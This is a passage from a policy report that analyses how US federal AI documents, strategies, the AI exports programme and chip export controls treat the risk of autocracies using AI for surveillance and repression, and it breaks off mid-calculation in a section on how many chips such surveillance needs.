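The competitive dynamics category, with 251 documents, covers the danger that companies or states will release unsafe AI because they are racing each other. A bill that urges America to beat China presents the race as a goal, so under the scoring rules it shouldn't count. If the model followed those rules, the figure leaves out much of the competition framing in federal documents.

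It would be surprising, however, if more than a third of federal AI documents warned about the dangers of a race. The model probably also counted some that only discuss staying ahead of China, in which case the 251 include both warnings about a race and support for competing in one. Either way, although 251 is about twelve times 21, the counts don't show that Washington cares twelve times as much about competition as about concentrated power.

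The count of 130 documents on disinformation and surveillance almost certainly overstates how much attention governments pay to autocracies. It includes a document whether it deals with fake videos of American candidates, foreign propaganda aimed at American voters, or a foreign government's surveillance of its own people. Many of the 130 could be about election deepfakes, which worried Congress enough that a Senate subcommittee devoted a hearing to them.

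The power centralization category is also broader than authoritarianism. It covers any group that gains too much power or wealth from AI, so its 21 documents could include a bill to give small companies access to computing power. If some of these documents are about business, the share of documents that address authoritarian power is even lower than 3.1%.

The same ambiguity weakens the expert ratings. Most of the comments that Saeri and colleagues published on power centralization are about companies. One expert noted that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of big American firms, now make up 38% of its value. Another worried that larger rivals could drive start-ups out of business, and a third worried about poorer countries that can't afford AI infrastructure. Only one described a government, which bought data from the largest AI companies and used it for surveillance. Since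 any loss above $100 billion counts as catastrophic, much of the 18% could reflect fears about the economy. The gap between expert concern and federal coverage may therefore have more to do with corporate power than with autocracy.

Some attention to autocracies may also be counted under other categories. One expert in the survey raised the treatment of the Uyghurs in a comment on discrimination. The model might likewise have placed a document about facial recognition in Xinjiang under discrimination, which 87 documents mention, or privacy, which 184 mention. A count of only the two closest categories would miss such a document.

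The counts for the two risk categories probably understate how much attention the government pays to the risk of democratic backsliding. Rules on how officials may use AI can protect people from their own government without mentioning concentrated power, and the counts leave out many of these rules. Hung and colleagues found that 392 of the 684 documents mention public administration, which includes police and courts, and that 269 of those set out specific measures for it. The counts also leave out general laws that don't mention AI and anything classified.

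### Scoring errors and unpassed bills

The model also tends to find coverage that isn't there, especially in text with a lot of language about governance, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. These errors inflate the counts and can badly distort small ones. If the model wrongly detected power centralization in 2% of the documents that don't discuss it, about 13 of the 21 mentions would be false.

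It is hard to know how often such errors happen. Before scoring the whole archive, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents, according to CSET. They chose the best-performing model and have been spot-checking its work since, but full validation is still under way. Power centralization is also among the least covered risks in the full archive of more than 1,000 documents, but this only weakly confirms the finding, because the archive contains the same federal documents and the same model scored them.

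Even an accurate count of mentions would be weak evidence of what the government does. A bill with one sentence about foreign dissidents and 40 pages on subsidies for American chip factories would count as a mention of surveillance, and a bill that covers the topic well may never pass. The study also gives every document equal weight, so an executive order that binds every agency counts the same as a minor bill. This could bias the result in either direction, depending on whether important documents cover repression more than minor ones.

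A forum post titled *Most AI governance doesn't govern* tries to distinguish mentioning a risk from enforcing rules about it. It scores 21 laws, frameworks and company policies on 29 risks, from 0 if a document doesn't address the risk to 3 if it has both rules and a way to enforce them. The average score is 0.64, and the post concludes that enforcement barely exists and that societal risks are almost entirely unaddressed.

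The average is misleadingly low, though, because most laws deal with only a few risks. A law that scored a perfect 3 on five of the 29 risks and 0 on the others would average 0.52, even if it did exactly what its drafters intended. The post's scale is more useful than its average because it shows what the federal count leaves out.

Most of these problems make the attention to repression abroad look greater than it is. The main exception is that some relevant documents may be filed under other categories. On the evidence so far, federal AI documents rarely treat concentrated power as a risk, and a modest error rate wouldn't change that. The case that they ignore digital repression is weaker, because they mention surveillance and disinformation about as often as dangerous capabilities. At most 151 documents mention either category. Someone could settle much of this by reading them and recording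 which ones concern a government's treatment of its own people, which became law and which received money.

### What senators and witnesses say

Officials' own words sometimes show why they raise a subject, which a count can't. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted passages of testimony into themes and found three that industry witnesses often raised and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building technology that promotes American values and interests. Leach calls the last theme "AI nationalism".

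Senator Chris Coons said China was insisting that its AI should reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party. He wanted to promote AI that "strengthens open markets, open societies, and democracy". This concern is about political values as well as market share, but it is mainly about which country's values AI will spread, and it doesn't lead directly to any help for people the Chinese government is watching.

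Other speakers cited China's political system when arguing about American regulation. Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of the AI company DeepMedia, accepted that Congress needed to act but warned it against China's "state-driven approach". Although there are good reasons not to copy Chinese rules on AI, the comparison can make a modest safeguard sound authoritarian, including one that would protect Americans from surveillance.

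Leach gives representative quotations but doesn't count how often each theme came up, so the study can't show that senators talked more about rivalry than about repression. It also likely understates how much Congress as a whole discusses foreign repression, because this subcommittee deals with privacy, technology and the law. A senator who cared about dissidents abroad might have raised them in a committee on foreign affairs instead.

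*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led Congress to give up on restraints at home. It quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". It also quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, without burdening developers with European-style rules. These remarks show that some influential lawmakers see AI this way, but not how common the view is, because they were selected to support the paper's argument.

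### National strategies outside the United States

Research on other countries covers more governments in less detail. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) examines the AI strategies of 74 countries and finds that most put economic and technological aims first. Human rights are a goal in 23 of them (about 31%) and national security in 15 (about 20%).

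On these figures, governments neglect human rights in their strategies, but not in favour of security. Of the 684 American documents, 415 mention the national security sector. This contrast can't show that the United States is unusually focused on security, because the study of American documents includes any that mention the armed forces, while the other study counts only the goals that a country sets for itself.

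A human rights goal need not concern foreign autocracies either. A country might adopt one to prevent bias in its welfare system, and an autocracy can put human rights in its own strategy without changing how it treats its critics. The figure of 23 therefore probably overstates how many strategies address AI-enabled repression. It could leave out strategies that raise the subject under foreign policy or security, but there can't be many of those, because so few strategies include security goals.

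Governments also seem to back their economic aims with concrete policies. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) compared the aims of national AI strategies with the policies meant to achieve them. In the most coherent strategies, strong funding for innovation supported the aim of competitiveness. Ethical aims often lacked suitable regulation. If that pattern is widespread, counting stated aims makes governments' attention to economic and ethical goals look more balanced than it is. But the paper gives its sample size only as "15-20" strategies, which is too vague to support a precise claim, and ethics covers much more than repression.

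Other researchers have used topic modelling, in which software finds groups of words that tend to appear together and people then decide what each group is about. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) lists studies that apply it to 12 national strategies, to China's data policies, and to AI policy in China, the EU and the United States. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025), which also uses the method, points out that the study of 12 strategies relied on some of the earliest ones, which contained more about leadership in AI. A study of newer strategies might find different topics.

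Topic modelling is good at showing what a set of documents is broadly about, but it is poorly suited to measuring how often they address this risk. A topic that a researcher labels "security" could include police databases, cyberattacks on hospitals and a rival's army. Topic modelling also wouldn't show whether a government mentioned facial recognition because it wanted to sell it, regulate it or keep it away from a dictator.

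None of these studies scores EU, British, Japanese or Indian documents for the risks that Hung and colleagues measured in American ones. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that its results come mostly from American documents and don't represent AI governance worldwide, and says it is working to add more countries. Until it does, nobody can use these counts to tell whether the United States pays more or less attention to AI-enabled repression than other democracies do.

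## What does United States AI policy say and do about autocracies?

American leaders of both parties have condemned autocracies for using AI to watch and censor people, but they have seldom acted to prevent it. Most US policy on AI and foreign countries protects American technology from theft, restricts sales to rivals or helps American companies win customers abroad. The programmes that deal directly with repression are mostly older than the AI strategies, and President Donald Trump's administration closed or cut back several of them in 2025.

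### Biden's 2024 memorandum

President Biden's (2024) *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25) told national security agencies how to develop and use AI. It warned that misused AI could "bolster authoritarianism worldwide", undermine democratic institutions and make human rights abuses easier.

Biden's main order on this concern gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for promoting international AI norms in line with democratic values, including human rights and privacy. The strategy had to cover competitors as well as allies. Several other agencies had to help, including the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid.

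Biden stated this aim and set a deadline. Norms can matter. If enough governments agreed that police should not scan crowds for protesters' faces, for example, companies would find it harder to defend selling police the software. But Biden proposed no particular limit, and no penalty for a government that ignored one. The deadline fell on 21 February 2025, a month after he left office. By then Trump had revoked the executive order on AI that the strategy was supposed to match.

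NSM-25 was much more specific about weapons. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute had 180 days to seek early access to at least two frontier models and test whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. The Energy Department had to test models for nuclear and radiological risks and report to the president every year. Voluntary tests could also address human rights "as appropriate", but Biden set no deadline or minimum number for human rights tests.

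Part of the difference comes from the risks themselves. Testers can check whether a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen, but repression often relies on abilities that also have ordinary uses. The same face-matching software can identify a missing child or a dissident, for example. Still, the government could have tested how cheaply a model can sort a million private messages by political loyalty, and whether its developer would notice it being used this way.

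Biden also treated American leadership in AI as a defence in itself, one that would help like-minded countries "prevent the unchecked spread of digital authoritarianism". On this view, losing the technological edge would "erode safety, human rights, and democratic norms worldwide". The idea that America protects freedom by staying ahead in AI predates Trump's return to office. NSM-25 also had a classified annex on countering adversaries' use of AI, so agencies may have done more than the public text shows.

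### Vance in Paris and the AI Action Plan

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that hostile foreign adversaries had "weaponized AI software to rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech", according to the transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He said that some authoritarian regimes had also stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance, capture foreign data and spread propaganda abroad. He promised that the administration would "block such efforts full stop".

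The action that followed this promise was narrower. Mobile World Live's *VP Vance comes out fighting on AI threats* reports a commitment to protect American AI and chip technology from theft. That could keep a regime from stealing a model, but it would not stop the regime from building its own software, buying it legally or downloading an open model. Much of what Vance listed also harms other countries more than the regime's own citizens.

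Vance also promised that American AI would "not be co-opted into a tool for authoritarian censorship" (Fox News, 2025). The promise seems to have been about what American models will and won't say, since he made it in the same sentence as a demand that AI stay "free from ideological bias" and went on to warn against excessive regulation. To keep the promise as worded, the government would have to find out which foreign governments use American AI and what they do with it, and Vance seems to have had no plan for that.

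The administration published its main AI strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. The introduction, reproduced with researchers' comments in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It says the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military advantages.

Two of the plan's recommendations deal with authoritarian uses of AI. One is that American diplomats should "counter authoritarian influence" in the international bodies that write technical standards, where Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, according to AGORA's text of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). These standards could affect what surveillance equipment does. If one required cameras to record each person's apparent ethnicity, every manufacturer that followed it would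 add the feature, and police forces would get it without asking.

The plan's instruction to diplomats is the closest it comes to a targeted measure, but the instruction is ambiguous. Diplomats are also supposed to promote innovation, and the same passage criticizes "burdensome regulations" from international bodies. If a group of countries proposed a strict limit on facial recognition in public places, an American delegate could cite the plan to support the limit because it would constrain Chinese police suppliers, or to oppose it because it would burden American ones.

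The other recommendation is that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. CAISI acted on this in September 2025 by publishing an evaluation in which models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Party narratives more often than the American models tested. A school or newspaper in Kenya can learn from such tests that a free Chinese model avoids certain subjects. The tests don't reduce censorship in China, and they also help American companies compete with Chinese ones.

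The plan gives a different rationale for its chip controls. It describes keeping advanced computing power from adversaries as a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security", without mentioning how those adversaries treat their people.

### The AI exports programme

Trump's largest initiative on AI abroad is a programme to sell American AI. *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order he signed the day the plan came out, directs the Commerce Department to help groups of companies export complete AI packages. A package includes chips and data centres, data systems, AI models, security, and applications for uses such as health care or education. The aim is to extend American leadership and "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries".

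The order doesn't mention repression or human rights. Companies must comply with existing export controls and rules on end users, the people or organisations that ultimately use a product. The Action Plan offers the packages to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", and those countries need not be democracies.

Commerce set out the selection rules in April 2026, in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Officials consider four things:

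- whether the proposal complies with the programme's requirements
- how far it would advance the goals of Trump's order
- its national security implications, including end uses and end users
- its cybersecurity

The rules restrict sellers much more than buyers. A group may not include a company based in, or controlled by, a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, and it may not offer an open model from such a company. But officials can approve a package for any foreign market if they think it serves the national interest, and the case for approval is stronger if the customer might otherwise choose technology from a country of concern. A group doesn't have to name its customers when it applies.

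If a friendly monarchy's interior ministry wanted a data centre, a language model and software to search police files, and a Chinese company was also bidding, the American offer would look more valuable under these rules. Nobody would have to ask at the selection stage whether the ministry jails its critics. Officials might ask later, because approval for the programme doesn't guarantee an export licence and the licensing rules can take human rights into account. But any software that needed no licence would escape that check. Approved groups can also get priority in licence reviews, so officials may feel pressure to decide quickly.

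The criteria include "end-use" and "end-user" risks, which officials could interpret as covering political repression. But these risks appear under national security, alongside cybersecurity and export compliance, so an official who rejected a close military partner over its treatment of dissidents would have little support in the text.

The International Trade Administration (2026) received 78 applications from companies for the AI export programme by the deadline, three times as many as officials expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026). Describing the programme, Commerce official David Fogel said, "This is a race America has to win."

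In November the department chose 33 groups, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the groups. It is too early to know which governments will buy from the groups or what those governments will use the systems for.

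### From democratic norms to American advantage

The National Security Strategy that the White House published in late 2025 helps explain why the programme has no human rights test. The strategy calls for American technology and standards, particularly in AI, to set the direction for the world. It also calls for good relations and trade with other countries without pressing democracy on them, and rejects earlier efforts to push the Gulf monarchies to change how they govern. Refusing AI to a Gulf government because of how it treats dissidents would fit badly with that policy.

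In June 2026 Trump replaced NSM-25 with a new memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It doesn't contain the terms "authoritarian" or "human rights". Trump criticises competitors for using military and intelligence AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", but gives this as background to a complaint that earlier administrations slowed American agencies down.

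Trump's memorandum again requires the State Department to write a strategy, but no longer for Biden's purpose of spreading democratic norms. Intelligence agencies study foreign AI that threatens American security, the economy or competitiveness, including how other governments use and regulate it. The State Department then works with allies on those threats. A regime's use of AI against its own citizens qualifies only if it also endangers the United States. It might, because a government that perfects a tracking system at home can use it on American diplomats or on exiles living in America. Repression by a small autocracy that poses no threat abroad would probably not qualify.

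Trump's memorandum bars the government's own security agencies from developing or using AI to "censor free speech" or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates". This dispute is about protection for people in the United States, and neither side's position would do much to help dissidents in countries such as Iran or Belarus.

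Like its predecessor, the new memorandum has a classified annex. But a secret programme can't do everything a public rule can, because software companies can't obey restrictions they don't know about, and unknown restrictions won't deter foreign police chiefs.

Trump didn't make the risk that AI empowers authoritarian regimes part of the latest federal AI initiative's job. In October 2026 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. According to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect and improve the lives of Americans. The other members named in the report run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology office and the government's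 personnel office. The force will also consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, who could raise the risk.

### Is American leadership itself a protection?

The administration would deny that it is ignoring autocracies. It argues that governments will buy AI from somebody, and that people everywhere are safer if the seller is American. In an editorial about the exports order, VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, presented American leadership as a way to reduce reliance on "systems from adversarial nations". Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the Action Plan would ensure "that the world continues to run on American technology", as SpaceDaily reported.

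This argument has some merit. According to comments that CNAS (2024) published on NSM-25, China's programme of digital investment abroad spreads surveillance tools to emerging markets, "often strengthening authoritarian regimes", and Chinese sellers can offer artificially low prices. Procurement data from Beraja and colleagues suggest that some of those sellers developed their products for Chinese police. American courts, journalists and shareholders can hold an American supplier to account. The US government can also cut off a customer, as it showed in June 2026 when it barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models.

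But American systems can also be used for repression. A model that summarises customer complaints for a bank can also sort intercepted messages for a secret police force. Replacing a Chinese supplier with an American one protects citizens only if the American company refuses some uses, either by choice or because its government requires it to. The exports programme doesn't require companies to refuse any uses. Washington could still threaten to withdraw the technology, but a government that sees every lost customer as a victory for China will find that threat hard to carry out.

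*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urges the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft and warns against merely approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. This distinction also matters for human rights, because helping a sale that would go ahead without federal support displaces no Chinese surveillance system and protects nobody. If the buyer does need an American loan or diplomatic support, the US government is in a good position to ask for something in return, such as an independent audit of how the police use the system.

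The claim that leadership protects people is therefore plausible for some sales but not for others. Researchers could test it by comparing how arrests of journalists or deletions of political posts changed after some countries chose American systems and similar countries chose Chinese ones. The programme's rules don't require anyone to collect that information.

### Money and staff

Trump's exports order directs agencies to support the chosen packages with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance. These tools already exist, so the order doesn't show how much new money the programme will get. In July 2026, officials warned that the Commerce and State departments had too few staff for their growing commercial work, IANS reported. Overstretched staff are unlikely to spend much time investigating a foreign customer's police.

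The United States also funds work that helps people resist repression, whether or not the regime uses AI. The National Endowment for Democracy, a nonprofit that Congress funds, gives grants to activists and independent journalists abroad. The Open Technology Fund supports software that gets around censorship and protects private messages. These tools can be useful whether the censorship is automated or done by people.

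Both organisations spent much of 2025 fighting for their funding. In March the US Agency for Global Media ended the Open Technology Fund's grant, then reversed the decision after the fund sued. The administration also withheld money that Congress had approved for the National Endowment for Democracy, which sued too. It also asked Congress to stop funding the endowment altogether. A grant that arrives late may not help a small group that has already dismissed its staff.

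The State Department lost expertise too. Its Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign disinformation, reported in 2023 on how China tries to shape information abroad, including by promoting digital authoritarianism. Congress let the center's legal authority expire in December 2024, and in April 2025 Rubio closed the office that succeeded it, accusing it of helping to censor Americans. That summer the department also cut staff in its human rights bureau, and USAID, which Biden had asked to help with the norms strategy, stopped operating independently.

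These cuts make it harder to respond in the future, because helping dissidents requires people who know them and can get money to them safely. The cuts were part of a much wider reduction in foreign aid, so they don't show that anyone considered the risk of AI-enabled repression and dismissed it.

### What Congress has done

Congress has examined the subject since at least May 2019, when the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on China's "digital authoritarianism."

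At least two later laws deal directly with technology and repression. The Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act of 2020 required the director of national intelligence to report on the technology China uses for mass surveillance in Xinjiang, including predictive policing, and to list Chinese companies that provide it. A defence law passed on 1 January 2021 gave the Open Technology Fund a statutory basis, with a mission that includes internet access in repressive countries.

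The two laws work differently. A report can identify targets for sanctions or export restrictions, but it doesn't oblige officials to act. The fund can help people directly, but its difficulties in 2025 show that being written into law doesn't guarantee steady funding.

Neither law is mainly about AI, and the counts by Hung and colleagues don't show how many bills on AI and repression became law. Much of the recent debate in Congress about AI and China has been about chips, which lawmakers can restrict and Chinese companies still need to buy.

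## Do AI chip export rules consider how governments treat their people?

American officials cited human rights abuses when they began restricting sales of AI chips to China in 2022. The current rules mainly address military use, smuggling and the supply of chips to American customers. They still keep chips from some repressive agencies, because those agencies also count as military users or appear on a trade blacklist.

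### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security first scores each chip on its total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips that score above a set threshold need a licence for certain destinations. Ordinary laptop processors score far below it.

The strictest rules apply to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. They also cover companies headquartered in those places, wherever they operate. The US imposed its embargo on China in response to the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989. But countries aren't added to or removed from the embargo list simply because their governments start or stop jailing critics.

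An exporter who needs a licence applies to the bureau, which consults other agencies. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason not to. Under "case-by-case" review, they weigh each application without a default answer. They also check who will own the chips and who could use them remotely, because a company can rent out computing power to customers it never meets.

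### The reasons officials give

When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, it accused China of using advanced computing to build weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. A 2024 rule in the Federal Register still listed mass surveillance as a concern, alongside radar and jamming, and cited a US intelligence assessment that China was pursuing AI for "mass surveillance and intelligent weapons platforms". But military uses came first. The bureau summarized the 2022 and 2023 rules as limits on chips "critical for military advantage".

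Repression is less prominent in the newer rules. The January 2026 rule that loosened controls on China doesn't mention it, and gives its aims as national security, foreign policy and American "technological superiority" (Federal Register, 2026). In November the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the controls again. The background section of its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives examples of the bureau's concerns: more effective weapons, cyberattacks and cyber-espionage, stolen algorithms and "weaponized disinformation".

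A year before the first of these two rules, the bureau tried to control AI chips worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, days before Biden left office, would have set different licensing terms for different groups of countries. It exempted shipments to 18 allies and partners, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. All 18 were democracies, but the list left out many other democracies, including India, so a country's place on it depended more on its ties to the United States than on its freedoms. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress that he didn't think it was "worth replacing".

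### What H200 exporters have to show

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the sales. The H200 is older than Nvidia's best chips but can still train and run advanced models. The January rule moved export applications for the H200, and for other chips with a processing performance score below 21,000 and memory speed under a set limit, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

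An exporter that wants this easier review has to make nine certifications. Three protect American buyers and America's lead. The exporter reports how many of the chips it has sold in the United States, shows that sales to China won't delay American orders, and sends China no more than half the total computing power it has shipped to American customers. Four deal with who uses the chips, including anyone who rents them remotely. The last two cover physical security at the buyer's site and tests by an independent American laboratory.

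None of the nine mentions human rights. The closest the January rule comes to a human rights test is two exclusions that the exporter has to certify. The first is that the chips are not for a "military end user", which US export rules have long defined to include a country's national police and intelligence agencies. The second is that no party to the deal is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports are restricted. Commerce has put some Chinese companies on that list for their part in the repression of Uyghurs.

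The export rules don't cover a private company that monitors or censors its own users. Tencent runs WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, and must enforce the government's censorship rules on it. Such a company can count as civilian, and the certifications don't require anyone to disclose whether H200 chips will be used to find and delete political messages.

Officials might still be able to refuse such a sale. In 2020 the bureau extended human rights considerations to nearly all licence reviews, and an application normally has to pass every policy that applies to it. But under the January rule, the chip policy "and its requirements" will apply if an application meets the criteria of more than one policy. Read literally, this lets the chip policy displace the human rights review. It may have been meant only to settle conflicts among the chip rules, but the rule doesn't make clear which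 reading is right.

### What Commerce approved and what Nvidia shipped

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released normally confidential licence records. The Commerce Department had approved the export of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to export, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals covered December 2025 through May 2026. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

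The approvals don't necessarily mean that many chips were shipped, because a licence only permits a sale. The records described the chips as "approved, not shipped" as of 11 May. On 14 July, Kessler told the same committee that there had been "very few shipments" of H200s and similar chips, and called the quantity "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

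Kessler's account soon went out of date. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, held up mainly by the Chinese government, which wants to depend less on American technology and had not approved large-scale imports.

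The records raise doubts even about the military test. All four named companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the Pentagon added some only after Commerce had approved their licences. Together they account for 272,000 of the chips, or 31%. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chair, said that Nvidia's applications also named two suspected "smuggling fronts". Gregory Meeks, its senior Democrat, accused Commerce of approving licences "with little scrutiny". Nvidia replied that the review took more than half a year and came with strict conditions. The critics Inquisitr quotes worried about security and smuggling, and none mentioned what Tencent or Baidu might do to Chinese users.

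When competition with China is the reason for a control, better relations with China become a reason to relax it. According to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), Commerce held off on adding the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, even though officials had flagged the companies as security risks. Beijing didn't have to change how it treats its own people to get this reprieve. Meeks complained that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip" and said that, by July, Commerce had added no Chinese company to the list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade.

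### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies that can't import Nvidia's best chips have been able to rent them in data centres abroad. The rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. It requires exporters to get a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country.

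Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that "significant" means a combined performance score of more than 12 million. To put that in terms of chips at the upper limit of the January rule:

12,000,000 ÷ 21,000 ≈ 571 chips

A Chinese company can therefore still rent a few hundred powerful chips without triggering the new requirement. Data centres can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among several linked sites, because the bureau adds the sites' scores together. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Officials review applications case by case.

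The American rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that social media companies use, because they "do not pose the same national security threat". That makes sense if the concern is weapons, but an official concerned about censorship would look at these systems early on, because they determine how many people see each post. China's internet regulator keeps a register of the influential ones.

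The bureau also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting rules. It chose these countries because buyers there might divert the chips elsewhere. The list includes both Brazil, a democracy, and Thailand, where the law heavily restricts criticism of the monarchy and a state agency is developing a Thai language model. *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, a Just Security article by researchers at the political rights monitor Freedom House, predicts that such models will probably build in the country's censorship. Under the new rule, Thailand could address Washington's stated concern by stopping smugglers, even if its language model is censored.

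### Bills in Congress

Several pending bills would tighten the controls further. The AI Overwatch Act would require licences for certain chips, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January despite White House opposition (Roll Call, 2026). The bill would also require Congress to be notified of sales to adversaries, much as it is for arms sales. The draft covered every chip at least as capable as Nvidia's H20 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval*, 2025).

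That low threshold matters for repression because a police force mostly needs to run models that others have trained. Nonnecke's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* says the H20 is weaker than the H200 but excellent for running trained models, and warns that promoting American chip exports could help authoritarian regimes use advanced AI more widely.

Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes two other bills. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced chips to prevent smuggling. The Remote Access Security Act, which overlaps with the November rule, would enable the Commerce Department to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad. In November, Republicans were trying to attach new chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

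The bills' supporters mostly talk about the Chinese military. According to W.Media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act* (2026), that bill would have the government review chip exports with military applications, restrict access by adversary militaries and encourage allies to rely on American AI. In a statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Mast said the Chip Security Act was about keeping chips from China's army and "winning the AI Arms Race". Democrats who oppose the H200 sales have also stressed military uses. None of these summaries and statements includes preventing repression among the aims. A bill's findings could still condemn repression, but they wouldn't oblige officials to refuse a sale.

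Some of the tools for enforcing chip export rules could still help protect human rights. If companies had to track their chips, an inspector could discover that processors sold to a bank had ended up in a police data centre. Congress would then have to decide whether that justified action when the police belonged to a friendly country.

### Sales to the Gulf monarchies

The Gulf monarchies are a clearer test of whether human rights affect chip sales, because they are both autocracies and American partners. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a huge AI infrastructure project with the United States. That November, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 in the Emirates and the state-backed Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, or the equivalent. In July 2026 the administration loosened controls on exports of AI chips, military equipment and satellites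 to the Emirates.

The Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements to the 2025 approvals. Such requirements can help keep chips and models from reaching China, but they don't prevent an interior ministry from using a data centre with those chips to watch its critics. The department didn't mention any limits on domestic surveillance when it announced the sales, though the full licence terms are not public and may contain some.

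Just Security notes that members of Congress and the Biden administration scrutinised G42 over its apparent ties to Emirati and Chinese companies that specialise in surveillance and spyware. The Emirati government has long used such tools against human rights defenders, and G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Under the current rules, G42 can buy chips that Nvidia may not sell even to a hospital in Shanghai.

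The administration could argue, as it does for its exports programme, that American involvement gives it some control. An American company that operates a data centre in the Emirates can cut off a customer, which is difficult once a local company owns the chips. But American rules give the operator a strong reason to watch for Chinese customers and little reason to question an Emirati ministry.

### Would fewer chips mean less repression?

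Autocracies already do a lot of surveillance without the chips that the US restricts. The Chinese police contracts that Beraja and colleagues studied date from 2013 to 2019, before the controls began and before the H200 existed. Russia and Iran, both under US arms embargoes, use AI to identify people on street cameras.

Reading private messages doesn't take many chips either. A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the numbers it learned in training) for each token, or piece of a word, that it reads:

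operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

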